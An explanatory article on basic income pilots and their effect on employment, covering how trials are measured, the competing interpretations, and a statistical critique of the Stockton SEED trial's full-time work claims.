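# Basic income pilots and employment: what the trials in Stockton, Finland and elsewhere found, and why the results are disputed

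## What a guaranteed income is and how trials measure its effect on work

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment that people can spend as they like and keep whether or not they work. It usually goes to a chosen group of people on low incomes for a fixed period. Governments and charities have tested such payments since the late 1960s, and pilots have multiplied in the past decade. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which allocated about $481 million to more than 40,000 people.

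Supporters of a guaranteed income have different aims. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) describes some who expect machines to take over jobs, some who want to remove welfare rules that penalise work, and some who want to reach poor people whom existing programmes miss. Those who expect jobs to disappear may be glad if the cash lets people work less, while those who want to remove the penalties on work are counting on people to work more.

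### Three kinds of payment

A universal basic income is the same kind of payment made to everyone in a country or community, with no end date. A negative income tax also guarantees a minimum, but the payment shrinks as the recipient's earnings rise.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The philosopher Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, traces much of the confusion to two disputes among supporters: whether rich and poor must get the same amount, and whether the amount must be enough to live on. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association, holds that everyone must get the same amount but leaves open whether it must be enough to live on, which Hoynes and Rothstein require. The Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for cash payments, uses "universal basic income" for a payment to everyone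 that covers basic needs and "guaranteed income" for an income floor that can be limited to those who need it most.

The choice of label affects which trials count as evidence. The review *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries* (Rizvi, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) includes negative income tax experiments. Corinth and Mayhew exclude them because the payment fell as earnings rose.

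Suppose a person who earns nothing takes a job that pays $1,500 a month. The amounts below are invented but plausible, and show how the three schemes work out.

| Scheme | Monthly income with no earnings | Monthly income with earnings of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income of $500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000, before any tax to fund it | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| The same, with a 50% tax on all earnings | $1,000 | $1,750 |
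| Negative income tax: $1,000 guarantee, withdrawn at 50% | $1,000 | $1,750 |

A negative income tax pays B = max(G − tY, 0), where G is the guarantee, t the withdrawal rate and Y the person's earnings. With a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone earning $1,500 a month receives $1,000 − $750, or $250. The payment reaches zero at earnings of G/t, here $2,000 a month, which is called the break-even point. For a given break-even point, a lower withdrawal rate means a smaller guarantee. Rizvi and colleagues give the example of a break-even point of $40,000 a year, where a 50% withdrawal rate allows a guarantee of $20,000 and a 25% rate allows only $10,000.

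The last two rows of the table match because, as Hoynes and Rothstein point out, a negative income tax is equivalent in accounting terms to a universal basic income with a flat tax. The two differ in how much money changes hands. The basic income sends our worker $1,000 and collects $750 in tax, while the negative income tax sends $250. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* proves that, with a linear income tax, the negative income tax can reproduce the outcome of the basic income exactly on a smaller budget. Under the basic income, someone who earns $4,000 a month would get $1,000 and pay $2,000 in tax, a net loss of $1,000. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) likewise observes that when suitably progressive taxes fund a basic income, only people with low market incomes gain on net.

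Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3 trillion, about three quarters of all federal spending in 2017. They note that no rich country had tried a basic income that met their full definition, even as a pilot. The evidence on how cash affects work therefore comes from payments that were smaller, shorter or more selective.

### Why cash might reduce work, and why it might raise it

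Economists split the effect of a payment on work into two parts. The income effect is the change in work that comes from being richer, with the pay for an extra hour unchanged. People tend to take more free time when they have more money. The substitution effect is the change that comes from keeping more or less of an extra hour's pay. Someone who earns $15 an hour and receives a fixed $500 a month still gains $15 from an extra hour of work. Under the negative income tax in the table, that hour adds only $7.50 to the person's income, so someone who takes an hour off gives up half as much income as before.

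A payment that never shrinks therefore has only an income effect, provided it adds to what the person already receives. If it replaces a means-tested benefit, it also has a substitution effect. For example, if a jobless person would lose an $800 monthly benefit by taking the $1,500 job, the job would raise their income by only $700. The lost benefit equals 53% of the pay, a share that economists call the participation tax rate.

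If the person also receives a guaranteed income of $500 and the benefit rules stay the same, they have $1,300 without the job and $2,000 with it. The gain from working is still $700, so the only change is that the person is $500 richer either way.

If the government instead replaces the benefit with an unconditional payment of the same $800, income without the job stays at $800, but income with the job rises to $2,300. Taking the job then adds $1,500 rather than $700, which encourages work. This is the substitution effect. The payment also has an income effect, because anyone who would have held the job anyway is now $800 better off and may work fewer hours. Trials that add cash and trials that replace a benefit therefore measure different things, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

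A guaranteed income payment may add less to a recipient's income than its full amount, because a benefit office may count it as income and cut other support. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Texas and Illinois whose organisers excluded people on federal disability benefits or in subsidised housing for this reason. Illinois also passed a law to protect several other benefits. Pilots also differ from a national scheme in their effect on taxes. A national scheme needs revenue, and higher tax rates reduce the reward for work, but a pilot's recipients face no new tax.

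The income effect predicts less work from people who can choose their hours and are already able to take a job. But a worker without savings may turn down a job across town because the car needs a $400 repair, or because a childcare centre charges a month's fees in advance. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) lists transport, job search and childcare as the main costs that cash is supposed to cover. Vivalt and colleagues add that cash could help people start a business, train, or hold out for a job that suits them better. Training and longer searches would lower employment at first, and any gain would come later, possibly after the payments had stopped.

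Hoynes and Rothstein expect the income effect to dominate in the short run. The barriers do affect some people, though, and trials are needed to find out how many, because this can't be worked out from theory.

### What the control group stands for

Nobody can observe what recipients would have done without the money, so trials compare them with a control group. A lottery assigns some applicants to a treatment group, which receives the payment, and the rest to the control group. Because only the lottery divides them, the two groups should be similar in health, skill, ambition and everything else, measured or not, apart from chance differences. Without a lottery, the people who get the cash may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect work, such as having the energy to fill in an application.

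People in the control group can still receive support. In the ten experiments that Rizvi and colleagues reviewed, they kept any ordinary state assistance they were entitled to. Vivalt and colleagues' trial paid the treatment group $1,000 a month and the control group $50, so it measures the effect of an extra $950 a month.

Imagine a town that is coming out of a recession. Four hundred people apply for a guaranteed income, and a lottery gives it to 200 of them for a year. These are the shares with a job:

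| | Start | End | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Control group | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| Treatment minus control | −4 | −1 | +3 |

An organiser and a critic could both describe the same trial accurately and still disagree about its effect on work. The organiser could report that employment among recipients rose by 12 points over the year, and the critic that recipients ended the year 1 point less likely to work than the control group, who got nothing. A 'difference-in-differences' calculation subtracts the control group's 9-point rise from the recipients' 12-point rise, which gives a gain of 3 points.

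The before-and-after figure is the least reliable of the three. Most of the 12-point rise came from the economic recovery, which also raised employment in the control group. Even in a flat economy, such figures tend to overstate a programme's effect, because people often apply for help when they have just lost a job, and many would have found another anyway. The Economic Security Project's review of more than 40 pilots nevertheless lists before-and-after figures from some cities alongside comparisons with control groups from others.

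The choice between the remaining two numbers is less obvious. The end-of-trial gap ignores the fact that recipients happened to start 4 points behind. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by assuming that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the payment. But a gap that arose by chance tends to narrow on its own. If half of it would have faded within the year, recipients would have finished 2 points behind without the payment. They finished 1 point behind, so the best estimate would be a gain of 1 point. Researchers with good data, such as Vivalt and colleagues, make this kind of correction statistically by adjusting the final comparison for what they knew about each person at the outset.

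In a large trial, the lottery produces groups with similar employment rates at the start, so the methods give nearly the same result. The starting rates can differ more in a small trial, and the choice of method can then determine whether the measured effect is positive or negative. To get comparable numbers from 30 American trials, Corinth and Mayhew used each study's own estimate where it fitted their definition of employment. Otherwise they calculated a difference-in-differences or, if the study did not report starting rates, used the difference between the groups at the end of the trial.

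### How certain a trial can be

With 200 people in each group, chance can shift the results considerably. A confidence interval shows by how much, giving the range of effects compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the 1-point gap at the end of the invented trial, the interval runs from about −11 to +9 points. The trial therefore could not distinguish a payment that put one recipient in ten out of work from one that helped nearly as many into it. With ten times as many people, the interval would narrow to roughly −4 to +2 points.

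Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty when the payment had no effect. In practice this means the 95% interval excludes zero. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant effect when the true effect is a given size. If the payment raised employment by 3 percentage points, a trial with 200 people in each group would have about a 9% chance of detecting it. For the customary 80% chance, it would need around 4,400 people in each group, which few charities or city governments can pay for.

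A finding of "no significant effect" can reflect a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or an ambiguous effect, according to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. To argue that a payment does not affect employment, a researcher has to show that the data rule out any change big enough to matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals, among other tools, for this. If a 2-point change would matter to a government, an interval from −1 to +1 is good evidence that the payment made no important difference, but an interval from −11 to +9 leaves open large changes in either direction.

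The interval accounts only for chance differences between the two groups, not for attrition, the loss of participants who stop answering surveys. Attrition can create a false effect if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

### What counts as work

Trials report several different things under the heading of employment:

- whether a person has any paid job;
- whether a person has a full-time job;
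- hours worked per week, usually with people out of work counted as zero;
- days employed over a year;
- earnings, for the person or the whole household.

Different measures of work can move in opposite directions. A parent who drops a second job still has a job, but works fewer hours and earns less. A cashier who goes from 25 hours a week to 40 raises the share of people working full time, but doesn't change the share with any job. Someone who found work in March and lost it in October would be recorded as jobless in a December survey, but a count of days employed would include those months of work.

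Even employment, the simplest measure, is defined differently across studies. Some American pilots counted unpaid care at home as employment. Corinth and Mayhew count only paid work, including self-employment and gig work, and measure it as close as possible to the final payment. People may start to look for jobs as the money runs out, so Vivalt and colleagues held their last main survey several months before the payments ended to avoid measuring that effect.

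Surveys, one of the trials' two sources of data, can cover hours, odd jobs and reasons for not working, but they rely on participants to reply, remember accurately and answer candidly. The wording of questions also affects the answers. In Vivalt and colleagues' trial, participants reported somewhat more income when interviewers asked about each source separately than when they asked for a single total.

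Administrative data are records that governments or employers keep for their own purposes, such as payroll and benefit registers. In the United States, employers report each worker's earnings to state unemployment insurance agencies every quarter. These reports don't depend on anyone's memory, and they continue after a participant stops answering researchers' calls. But they omit some independent contracting and other irregular work, so a person who leaves a payroll job to drive for a delivery app can look unemployed. Researchers also need participants' permission to use the records and a way to match each participant to them. In Vivalt and colleagues' trial, 87.5% of participants agreed, and the researchers could match a little over 70% of those to the state files.

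## Three readings of the pilot results

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same trial results. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) cites three headlines about a single study. According to one, "no-strings cash leaves the poor worse off"; according to another, the results "further prove guaranteed income's critical role in supporting families"; and according to the third, the report card on guaranteed income is "still incomplete".

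Campaigners for cash payments tend to argue that the money helps people work. Many economists, and most opponents of the policy, argue that the payments lead people to work less. Others think the pilots prove less than either group claims, or that employment is the wrong way to judge them.

### Cash helps people work

Michael Tubbs, who was elected mayor of Stockton, California, in 2016, launched the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) in 2019 with help from the Economic Security Project. SEED gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. Stacia West of the University of Tennessee and Amy Castro of the University of Pennsylvania evaluated the trial. Tubbs later founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network of city leaders who support guaranteed income.

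Their argument starts with people who want a better job but can't afford to look for one. In Stanford eCorner's *Security Breeds Opportunity* (2020), Tubbs tells the story of Tomas, a recipient who worked for an hourly wage and had no paid leave. Taking time off for a job interview would have cost him $200, which he couldn't risk while living from one pay cheque to the next. His first $500 payment covered the loss, so he went to the interview and got a job with better benefits and shorter hours, which left him more time for his children. Tubbs counts this as a success, and Tomas evidently did too, but a trial that measured only weekly hours would show him working less.

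Everyday expenses can also be obstacles to work. Tubbs told Ratnesar, in *The Big Question*, that people can't pay for an interview outfit or for the car repair they need to get to the interview. SEED's organisers gave the example of someone who needs a new car battery to get to work the next day. Existing benefits help with food, housing and medical care but don't cover a car battery.

Looking for work also takes time. *Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021) argues that workers who owe all their wages before earning them can't give up a shift to train or apply for jobs. With the extra $500, some recipients dropped part-time shifts or gig work to finish an internship or a course that led to a full-time job or a promotion. One man in his thirties had been eligible for a real estate licence for more than a year but could not afford to take time off to complete it. Castro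 told CBS News, in *Experiment in guaranteed income leads to more work and better health*, that many people eligible for full-time work could not miss even one shift to apply for it.

The last step concerns risk. A recipient whom West and colleagues call Kent quit his job because he knew the payments would support him until an internship came along. The researchers also think constant worry about money uses up the attention people need to plan ahead. But they found that some women who looked after relatives could not take such risks, because their families needed more help than $500 a month could buy.

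The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income and Employment in California* (2026) adds that cash lets people leave unsafe jobs, and that better mental health and stable housing help them keep new ones. It says that recipients who cut their hours often gave up a second job or overtime to care for their families. That may be true, but it makes the position hard to test, because both a move into full-time work and a cut in hours can count in favour of cash. Supporters need to say in advance which result would count against it.

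The interviews in Stockton are good evidence that cash can help in these ways, but not of how often it does. Employment rises overall only if more recipients find work because of the money than stop working because of it.

Supporters also object to the way means-tested benefits penalise earning. West and colleagues describe Pam and Jim, a couple with three children who moved on and off cash assistance as their work changed. Earning more changed their eligibility, so they struggled to become financially stable. A guaranteed income removes this penalty only if it replaces the benefit, and SEED's organisers believed that cash should supplement the safety net, not replace it. Their trial therefore could not test this part of the argument. Landry thinks the American pilots in general add little to it.

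The Economic Security Project also estimates that administering work requirements for benefits can cost a state more than $250 million a year, and would rather spend that money on unconditional payments.

### Cash reduces work

Economists who expect basic income to reduce work base this on the income effect, the tendency of people with more money to take more free time. They can accept that Tomas found a better job. The cost of an interview stops only people who have been offered one and have no savings, while anyone with some control over their hours can use extra money to work a little less.

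In The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* (2026), a free-market critic argues that the best pilots confirm the theory that a basic income reduces employment. Employment fell on average in the four largest trials that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, although the average effect across all their randomised trials was slightly positive. In The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* (2025), Eva Vivalt, who co-wrote the study of the Texas and Illinois trial, similarly said that the larger and more credible studies tended to find worse effects, while the press preferred small pilots with good news.

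Critics have other reasons to distrust the small pilots. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* (2024) notes that many participants stopped answering surveys, and that some trials ran during the pandemic, when poor households were also receiving other government aid. It adds that we learn little when people with extra money report that it is easier to make ends meet.

Opponents also object to the cost of a national scheme. The Daily Economy's critic argues that a universal payment would send money to many people who are not poor. In theory it could replace other welfare programmes, but agencies and interest groups would defend those programmes, so taxpayers would probably pay for both. Donors or temporary budget surpluses usually fund the pilots, so the pilots leave out these costs. The philanthropist John Arnold, whom Landry quotes, says housing would become more expensive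 if everyone in a town received $1,000 a month. He therefore thinks the pilots show the most a national programme could achieve.

Landry replies that a national programme could also have benefits that a pilot can't show. If enough people worked less, for example, employers might have to raise wages to attract staff. Corinth and Mayhew warn that the pilots may not predict the effects of a permanent, universal payment, and The Daily Economy's critic repeats this warning against supporters. If the warning is right, it also weakens the opponents' case, because the fall in employment in the larger pilots may not predict what such a payment would do either.

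Many opponents believe that working less harms the recipients themselves. They argue that part of the cash only replaces lost earnings, and that people who work less may lose their chance to enter the middle class. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has similarly argued that cash for families may leave children worse off in the long run if their parents work less.

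Landry answers that recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial saw their incomes and employment rise steeply over three years, only somewhat less than the control group did. This shows that the payments did not stop people from moving up, but not that they were harmless. Incomes and employment also rose in the control group, and the critics are worried about the gap between the two groups.

The critic in The Daily Economy would rather make work easier to find through lower taxes, lighter regulation and fewer licensing rules. The critic also proposes "empowerment accounts", which would merge existing welfare programmes into one flexible sum for people who already qualify. Recipients who are able to work would have to do so.

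A person can accept that cash payments reduce work and still support them. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the article in The Argument as a disappointed supporter, thinks more free time for the working poor is a good thing. She was dismayed because recipients worked a little less but reported no lasting improvement in stress or life satisfaction.

### The pilots settle less than either side claims

Jack Landry works at the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that supports guaranteed income. He reviewed four American trials that met strict standards, including a large sample, a published analysis plan and similar survey response rates in the treatment and control groups. He concludes that cash has little effect on work in either direction. His combined estimate is that recipients worked about half an hour less a week, which he considers too small to be a central concern. But he finds no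 sign that the money led to better jobs or higher wages. In the Texas and Illinois trial, the only one of the four to examine barriers to work in detail, recipients were no less likely than the control group to miss work for lack of transport or childcare. That counts against the mechanism Tubbs describes, at least for most people.

The money did have direct benefits. Recipients in most of the trials spent more, largely on necessities, with almost no sign of extra spending on alcohol, drugs or gambling. Beyond that, Landry found few consistent improvements in health, education or the number of new businesses. He was most discouraged by the weak results for food security and money-related stress, since one would expect extra income to help quickly with both. He offers several explanations.

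One reading is that the payments were small for the number of people who shared them. The Compton Pledge, a trial in California, paid an average of $438 a month to households of 4.4 people, or about $100 per person. The payments raised household income by about 13%, and fewer than 350 of the households that received them answered the survey, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

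Researchers may also have expected too much of the payments because richer people tend to be healthier and happier. Richer people often have other advantages too, so their income explains only part of the difference. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, assumes that only 20% of the link between a child's family income and later earnings is causal. Landry applies the same share to Compton, where an extra $5,000 a year would then make a household on $40,000 do about as well as a typical household on $41,000, rather than one on $45,000.

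A third explanation is that people use cash for different things. If one recipient in ten wants to start a business, and the money raises those people's chance of doing so by 20 percentage points, the share of all recipients who start one rises by only 2 points. Even the Texas and Illinois trial, the largest that Landry reviewed, could not rule out an increase of that size. Sarah Miller, one of the researchers on that trial, told The Argument that one person buys a car, another takes a holiday and a third spends the money on children, so the average shows very little.

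Finally, some supporters expected people to work less and spend the time on study, their children or a new business. Recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial did work less than the control group, but by less than ten minutes a day, which left almost no extra time for any of these.

These explanations fit some results better than others. Small payments are a plausible reason for the weak findings in Compton, but less so in Texas and Illinois, where recipients got $1,000 a month. Differences in how people spend the money can explain why few started businesses, but not why stress fell only briefly, since any recipient might worry less with more money in the bank. Landry accepts that this is a problem for the theory that cash frees people from a trap of scarcity, but leaves open the possibility that permanent payments would do more.

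He also objects to treating the pilots like drug trials, in which a good result leads to approval. Whether to adopt a guaranteed income also depends on how a government pays for it and on what voters value, which cannot be settled by running a pilot. His own case is that the money directly reduces poverty and hardship while it lasts, and that nobody expects most other social programmes to pay for themselves. J-PAL North America, which promotes randomised trials, takes a similar view in its *North America Monthly Newsletter* (2026), writing that cash is probably no "poverty panacea" but can still make a meaningful difference.

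### Employment as the wrong test

Widerquist, in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, goes further and tells supporters to stop arguing about hours. A payment large enough to live on necessarily lets poor people refuse a job, which he considers one of its merits because it gives them an alternative to working too hard for too little. He criticises Tubbs for boasting that recipients in Stockton worked more. He argues that small payments to people who work little often lead to more work, while larger payments to full-time workers often lead to less. A supporter who celebrates the increase will therefore have trouble defending a more generous trial that finds a decrease.

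Others object to how journalists described the Texas and Illinois results. The head of UpTogether, a charity that runs guaranteed income programmes, complained in Fortune (2024) that many reporters and pundits had taken the trial to show that cash makes people "less productive". The basic income campaigner Scott Santens compared the cut in hours to a slightly longer lunch break.

The writer Matt Bruenig rejects judging cash by what it leads people to achieve. In Bruenig and Piper's *Mad Libs* (2025), he argues that welfare states pay cash to make incomes more equal and to support people who can't earn. Nobody calls an old-age pension a failure because the pensioner still has no job. Piper replies that a programme needs a measurable goal, because otherwise a government can't tell whether the next dollar would do more good as cash or as housing or health care.

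Bruenig's comparison is persuasive for pensioners, children and disabled people, whom nobody expects to support themselves. It is less useful for judging the pilots, because many recipients were working-age adults. The dispute is about whether those adults should be free to work less at public expense, which the pension example doesn't settle.

### Who launched the pilots, and why

Advocates started many of the pilots to build support for a policy. Tubbs told The Nation, in *A Young Mayor Makes the Case for a Guaranteed Income*, that Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project approached him because her organisation was looking for a city to host a trial. According to the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice, donors supplied SEED's entire $3 million budget, including $1 million from the Economic Security Project.

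SEED's organisers said openly that they wanted to prove to sceptics that poverty comes from a lack of cash, not of character. Because they believed that data alone would not change minds, they set aside 25 of the 125 recipients to tell their stories in public. SEED's press release *Guaranteed Income Increases Employment, Improves Financial and Physical Health* (2021) presented the first results as an answer to the claim that cash discourages work. Congress was debating pandemic aid at the time. Tubbs told Ratnesar that the obstacle was political will. He founded his network because members of Congress need votes from the cities its mayors lead.

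The evaluators were close to the campaign. Mayors for Guaranteed Income's *Year in Review 20-21* lists West and Castro alongside the network's leaders, and the network's executive director, Sukhi Samra, co-wrote the first-year evaluation of SEED. According to Evidence for Action's *Study*, West and Castro also founded a research centre that lists "narrative change" among its specialisms.

Critics of the pilots also have commitments. The Foundation for Government Accountability (FGA) calls guaranteed income programmes socialist and wants states to ban them, as Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have done. The Daily Economy's critic is promoting a rival welfare plan. The American Enterprise Institute, where Corinth and Mayhew work, takes no position as an institution, but some of its fellows have argued against guaranteed income for years.

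These motives are a reason to check a result, but they don't make it false. A properly run lottery produces comparable groups whoever pays for it, and a donor's hopes can't change the wages that employers report to the state. Motives have more influence over which outcomes researchers measure and publicise. They may also affect surveys if grateful recipients give the answers they think the organisers want. To reduce these risks, SEED published its analysis plan, kept the 25 storytellers out of the main research sample and had a separate foundation pay for the evaluation.

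Readers can often catch a misleading claim by looking at the control group. Piper gives an example from Denver, where a project for homeless people advertised a "remarkable increase" in home rental and ownership among everyone it paid. By the end, 44% of those who received $1,000 a month had found housing, but so had 43% of the control group, who received $50. The data were sound, but the larger payment made almost no difference to whether people found housing.

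Sponsors also sometimes get results they would not have chosen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a supporter of basic income, backed the Texas and Illinois trial, which found that recipients worked less. The Editors, who oppose guaranteed income, credited his team with a serious study. Landry's review likewise did not bear out many of the hopes that his own institute's allies had for cash payments.

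### What they disagree about

Most of the dispute turns on questions of fact:

- Can a trial with a few hundred participants show that cash raised employment? Tubbs relies on the result from Stockton, while critics suspect that chance or attrition produced it.
- What does the control group receive? Most American pilots added cash to the benefits that both groups already had, so they could not test whether removing the penalty on earning leads to more work.
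- How much do people cut back when they receive a large payment for several years? Landry considers the reduction minor, and opponents see a cost to recipients and taxpayers.
- How should researchers combine pilots of very different size and quality? The average can be a small rise or a clear fall in employment, depending on which trials count most.
- Would people respond to a permanent payment for everyone as they do to a temporary payment for a few? Supporters hope that lasting security would bring larger benefits, while opponents expect a greater loss of work and higher taxes.

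The remaining disagreement is about values. Opponents see it as a drawback of basic income if people with more money choose to do less paid work, while Widerquist considers that one of the reasons to adopt the policy.

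## Stockton: whether a small trial can show a rise in employment

Campaigners often cite the Stockton trial as proof that cash helps people into full-time work. In February 2019, SEED began paying 125 residents $500 a month on prepaid debit cards. The organisers planned 18 months of payments but extended them to 24, ending in early 2021.

The evaluators chose 42 census tracts where the median household income was no higher than the city's, $46,033, and sent invitations to 4,200 randomly selected households there. Each household decided who would reply, and there was no income limit for applicants. About one person applied for every nine invitations, 478 in all. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, report that a lottery then gave 131 of them the payment and put 200 in a control group that answered surveys. Researchers planned to follow the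 other 147 only through government records.

The lottery makes the groups comparable, but only among people who were willing to answer the invitation letter. Several recipients told interviewers that they had thrown the letter away as a scam and retrieved it after reading about SEED elsewhere. Other residents stayed away for fear of losing benefits. Some lottery winners turned the money down, and the evaluators replaced them with people from the records-only group (Martin-West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Pre-Analysis Plan*; the first two names are earlier surnames of West and Castro). This weakens the comparison a little, because the control group still included people who would have refused.

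### Which recipients the figures cover

The number of recipients varies between documents. There were 125 main recipients and five or six reserves in case someone became seriously ill, which explains the totals of 130 and 131. West and colleagues left the 25 storytellers out of the core research sample, reducing it to 100, because contact with journalists might have affected the storytellers' behaviour or survey answers. The evaluators planned to analyse the storytellers separately and add them to the main results only if they did not differ significantly from the other participants.

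In the final paper, however, West and Castro exclude 14 storytellers, not 25, because their outcomes differed. They do not account for the other 11. Their main sample has 198 controls and 110 recipients, which is the 131 minus the 14 storytellers and seven people who withdrew.

Removing people because of their outcomes can distort a comparison, especially when nobody removes similar people from the control group. Suppose 40% of the 110 recipients worked full time. If 60% of the storytellers did, adding them back would raise the share to 42%. If only 20% did, it would fall to 38%. Either change is about 2 points, and the gap between recipients and controls after a year was only 3 points.

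### A 12-point rise or a 3-point gap

West and colleagues published these shares of people in full-time work in March 2021:

| | February 2019 | February 2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 28% | 40% | +12 |
| Controls | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Recipients minus controls | −4 | +3 | +7 |

The recipients' rise was 7 points larger than the control group's (the difference-in-differences), and Corinth and Mayhew list the same effect for Stockton. The gap between the two groups at the end of the year was 3 points.

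The most widely repeated version of the result came from SEED's press release, which announced that recipients had found full-time work at "more than twice the rate" of non-recipients. This appears to come from dividing the 12-point rise among recipients by the 5-point rise among non-recipients, which gives 2.4. After those rises, 40% of recipients had full-time work against 37% of non-recipients, so recipients were 1.08 times as likely to have a full-time job. Readers of the press release could easily conclude that they were twice as likely.

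The figures also do not show how many people found full-time jobs. The share in full-time work rises by 12 points if 12 people in 100 find full-time jobs and nobody loses one, or if 20 find them and eight lose them. The ratio of the two groups' gains is sensitive to small differences in the control group's gain, because that gain was small. If the control group had gained 8 points instead of 5, the ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 2.4.

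The effect could be closer to 7 points or to 3, depending on what would have happened to the recipients' 4-point deficit without the money. If half of it would have closed anyway, the best estimate is a gain of 5 points. The starting point is also uncertain. West and Castro report that in December 2018, two months before the first payment, 25% of recipients and 32% of controls worked full time. Measured from December to the same endpoint, the difference-in-differences would be 10 points. The groups were already 7 points apart before anyone received money, so a difference of that size can easily arise without it.

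### How much could be chance

The end-of-year gap is the simplest result to check. Suppose that all 100 core recipients and 200 controls answered, and that one person's job did not affect another's. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the lottery were run again, is then

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 200) ≈ 0.060,

or 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from about −9 to +15. With 100 recipients, each person counts for a full point. If four fewer of them had been in full-time work that February, the recipients would have finished behind the controls.

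The interval around the 7-point difference-in-differences probably includes zero too. The interval's width depends on how well people's employment in the first survey predicts their employment a year later. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the interval runs from −4 to +18 points, and if it is 0.7, from −2 to +16. The correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 for the interval to exclude zero.

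A trial of this size would probably have missed any realistic effect. It would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true effect were at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 17 percentage points. The table shows the chance of detecting smaller effects, and what a trial would need to detect them reliably. It assumes that 37% of people would work full time without the payment, and that such a trial would have as many controls as recipients.

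| True rise in full-time work | Chance of a significant result in Stockton | Recipients needed for an 80% chance | Cost of payments at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8% | 4,100 | $49 million |
| 5 points | 13% | 1,500 | $18 million |
| 7 points | 21% | 770 | $9 million |
| 12 points | 51% | 260 | $3 million |
| 17 points | 80% | 130 | $1.6 million |

In Stockton, a gap in full-time work had to be about 12 percentage points or more to be statistically significant. So if cash really raised full-time work by 5 points, any significant rise measured in a trial like this would be more than twice the true effect.

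West and Castro themselves calculated that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was f = 0.30, where f measures how far apart the group averages are relative to the variation within groups. For full-time work, that would mean a difference of nearly 30 percentage points. Even if they meant 0.30 standard deviations, the difference would be about 14 points. They explain that the cost of the payments kept the sample small.

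Martin-West and colleagues did not design the trial to measure employment. They chose swings in monthly income, psychological distress and physical functioning as the main outcomes, partly because they expected their sample to be large enough to detect effects on these. They listed employment status under "additional measures", along with age and housing costs. When researchers measure many outcomes, some are likely to appear to improve by chance, so a result they had not planned to test for needs to be confirmed in another trial.

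### The people who did not answer

These calculations overstate the trial's precision because they assume that everyone answered the surveys. After a year, 87 of the 110 recipients completed the questions on psychological distress, but only 88 of the 198 controls did. If similar numbers answered the question about full-time work, the interval around the 3-point gap widens to about −11 to +17 points.

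The difference in response rates, 79% against 44%, is a bigger problem because it could bias the result. Controls with new full-time jobs may have been too busy to answer, which would make the cash look more effective than it was. Controls who had lost their jobs may have moved away, which would make it look less effective.

Martin-West and colleagues had promised that, if attrition was worrying, they would calculate how far the missing participants could have changed the results. West and Castro did not do this. They report that attrition was unrelated to which group people were in, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which show that they had kept about 55% of recipients and 35% of controls by the end of the study.

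A rough version of the promised calculation puts the effect on full-time work anywhere from −37 to +34 percentage points. To match the controls' lower response rate, we have to discard about 44% of the recipients who answered. If we discard as many full-time workers as possible, none of the remaining recipients work full time. If we discard as few as possible, 71% do. We then subtract the 37% of controls who worked full time. The true effect is probably much closer to the middle of this range, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about people who did not answer.

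### The final results

West and Castro published the final results in the Journal of Urban Health in 2023. The pandemic began just after the first year of payments, so they separately analysed the year before the pandemic, the second year of payments, and the six months after payments ended.

The researchers also changed the measure of employment to count stay-at-home parents and other unpaid carers as employed, along with full-time and part-time workers. They left out students, retired people and those who could not work because of a disability, which reduced the one-year comparison to 46 recipients and 65 controls. After adjusting for employment at the start, about 90% of recipients and 80% of controls counted as employed.

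The difference was not statistically significant. If the payment had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. The reported test statistic implies a gap of about 9 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +22. By contrast, psychological distress fell significantly in the first year.

These figures cannot confirm or refute the earlier claim about full-time work, because the new measure does not distinguish full-time from part-time jobs. The measure would also rise if someone stopped looking for a job to care for a parent, even though that person was no closer to paid work.

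West and Castro found no significant effect in the second year or after the payments ended either. But each of these comparisons adjusts for people's employment at the end of the previous period, so it mainly measures further change. If recipients had gained jobs in the first year and kept them in the second, the second-year effect could be close to zero, so the later results do not show that any early gain disappeared.

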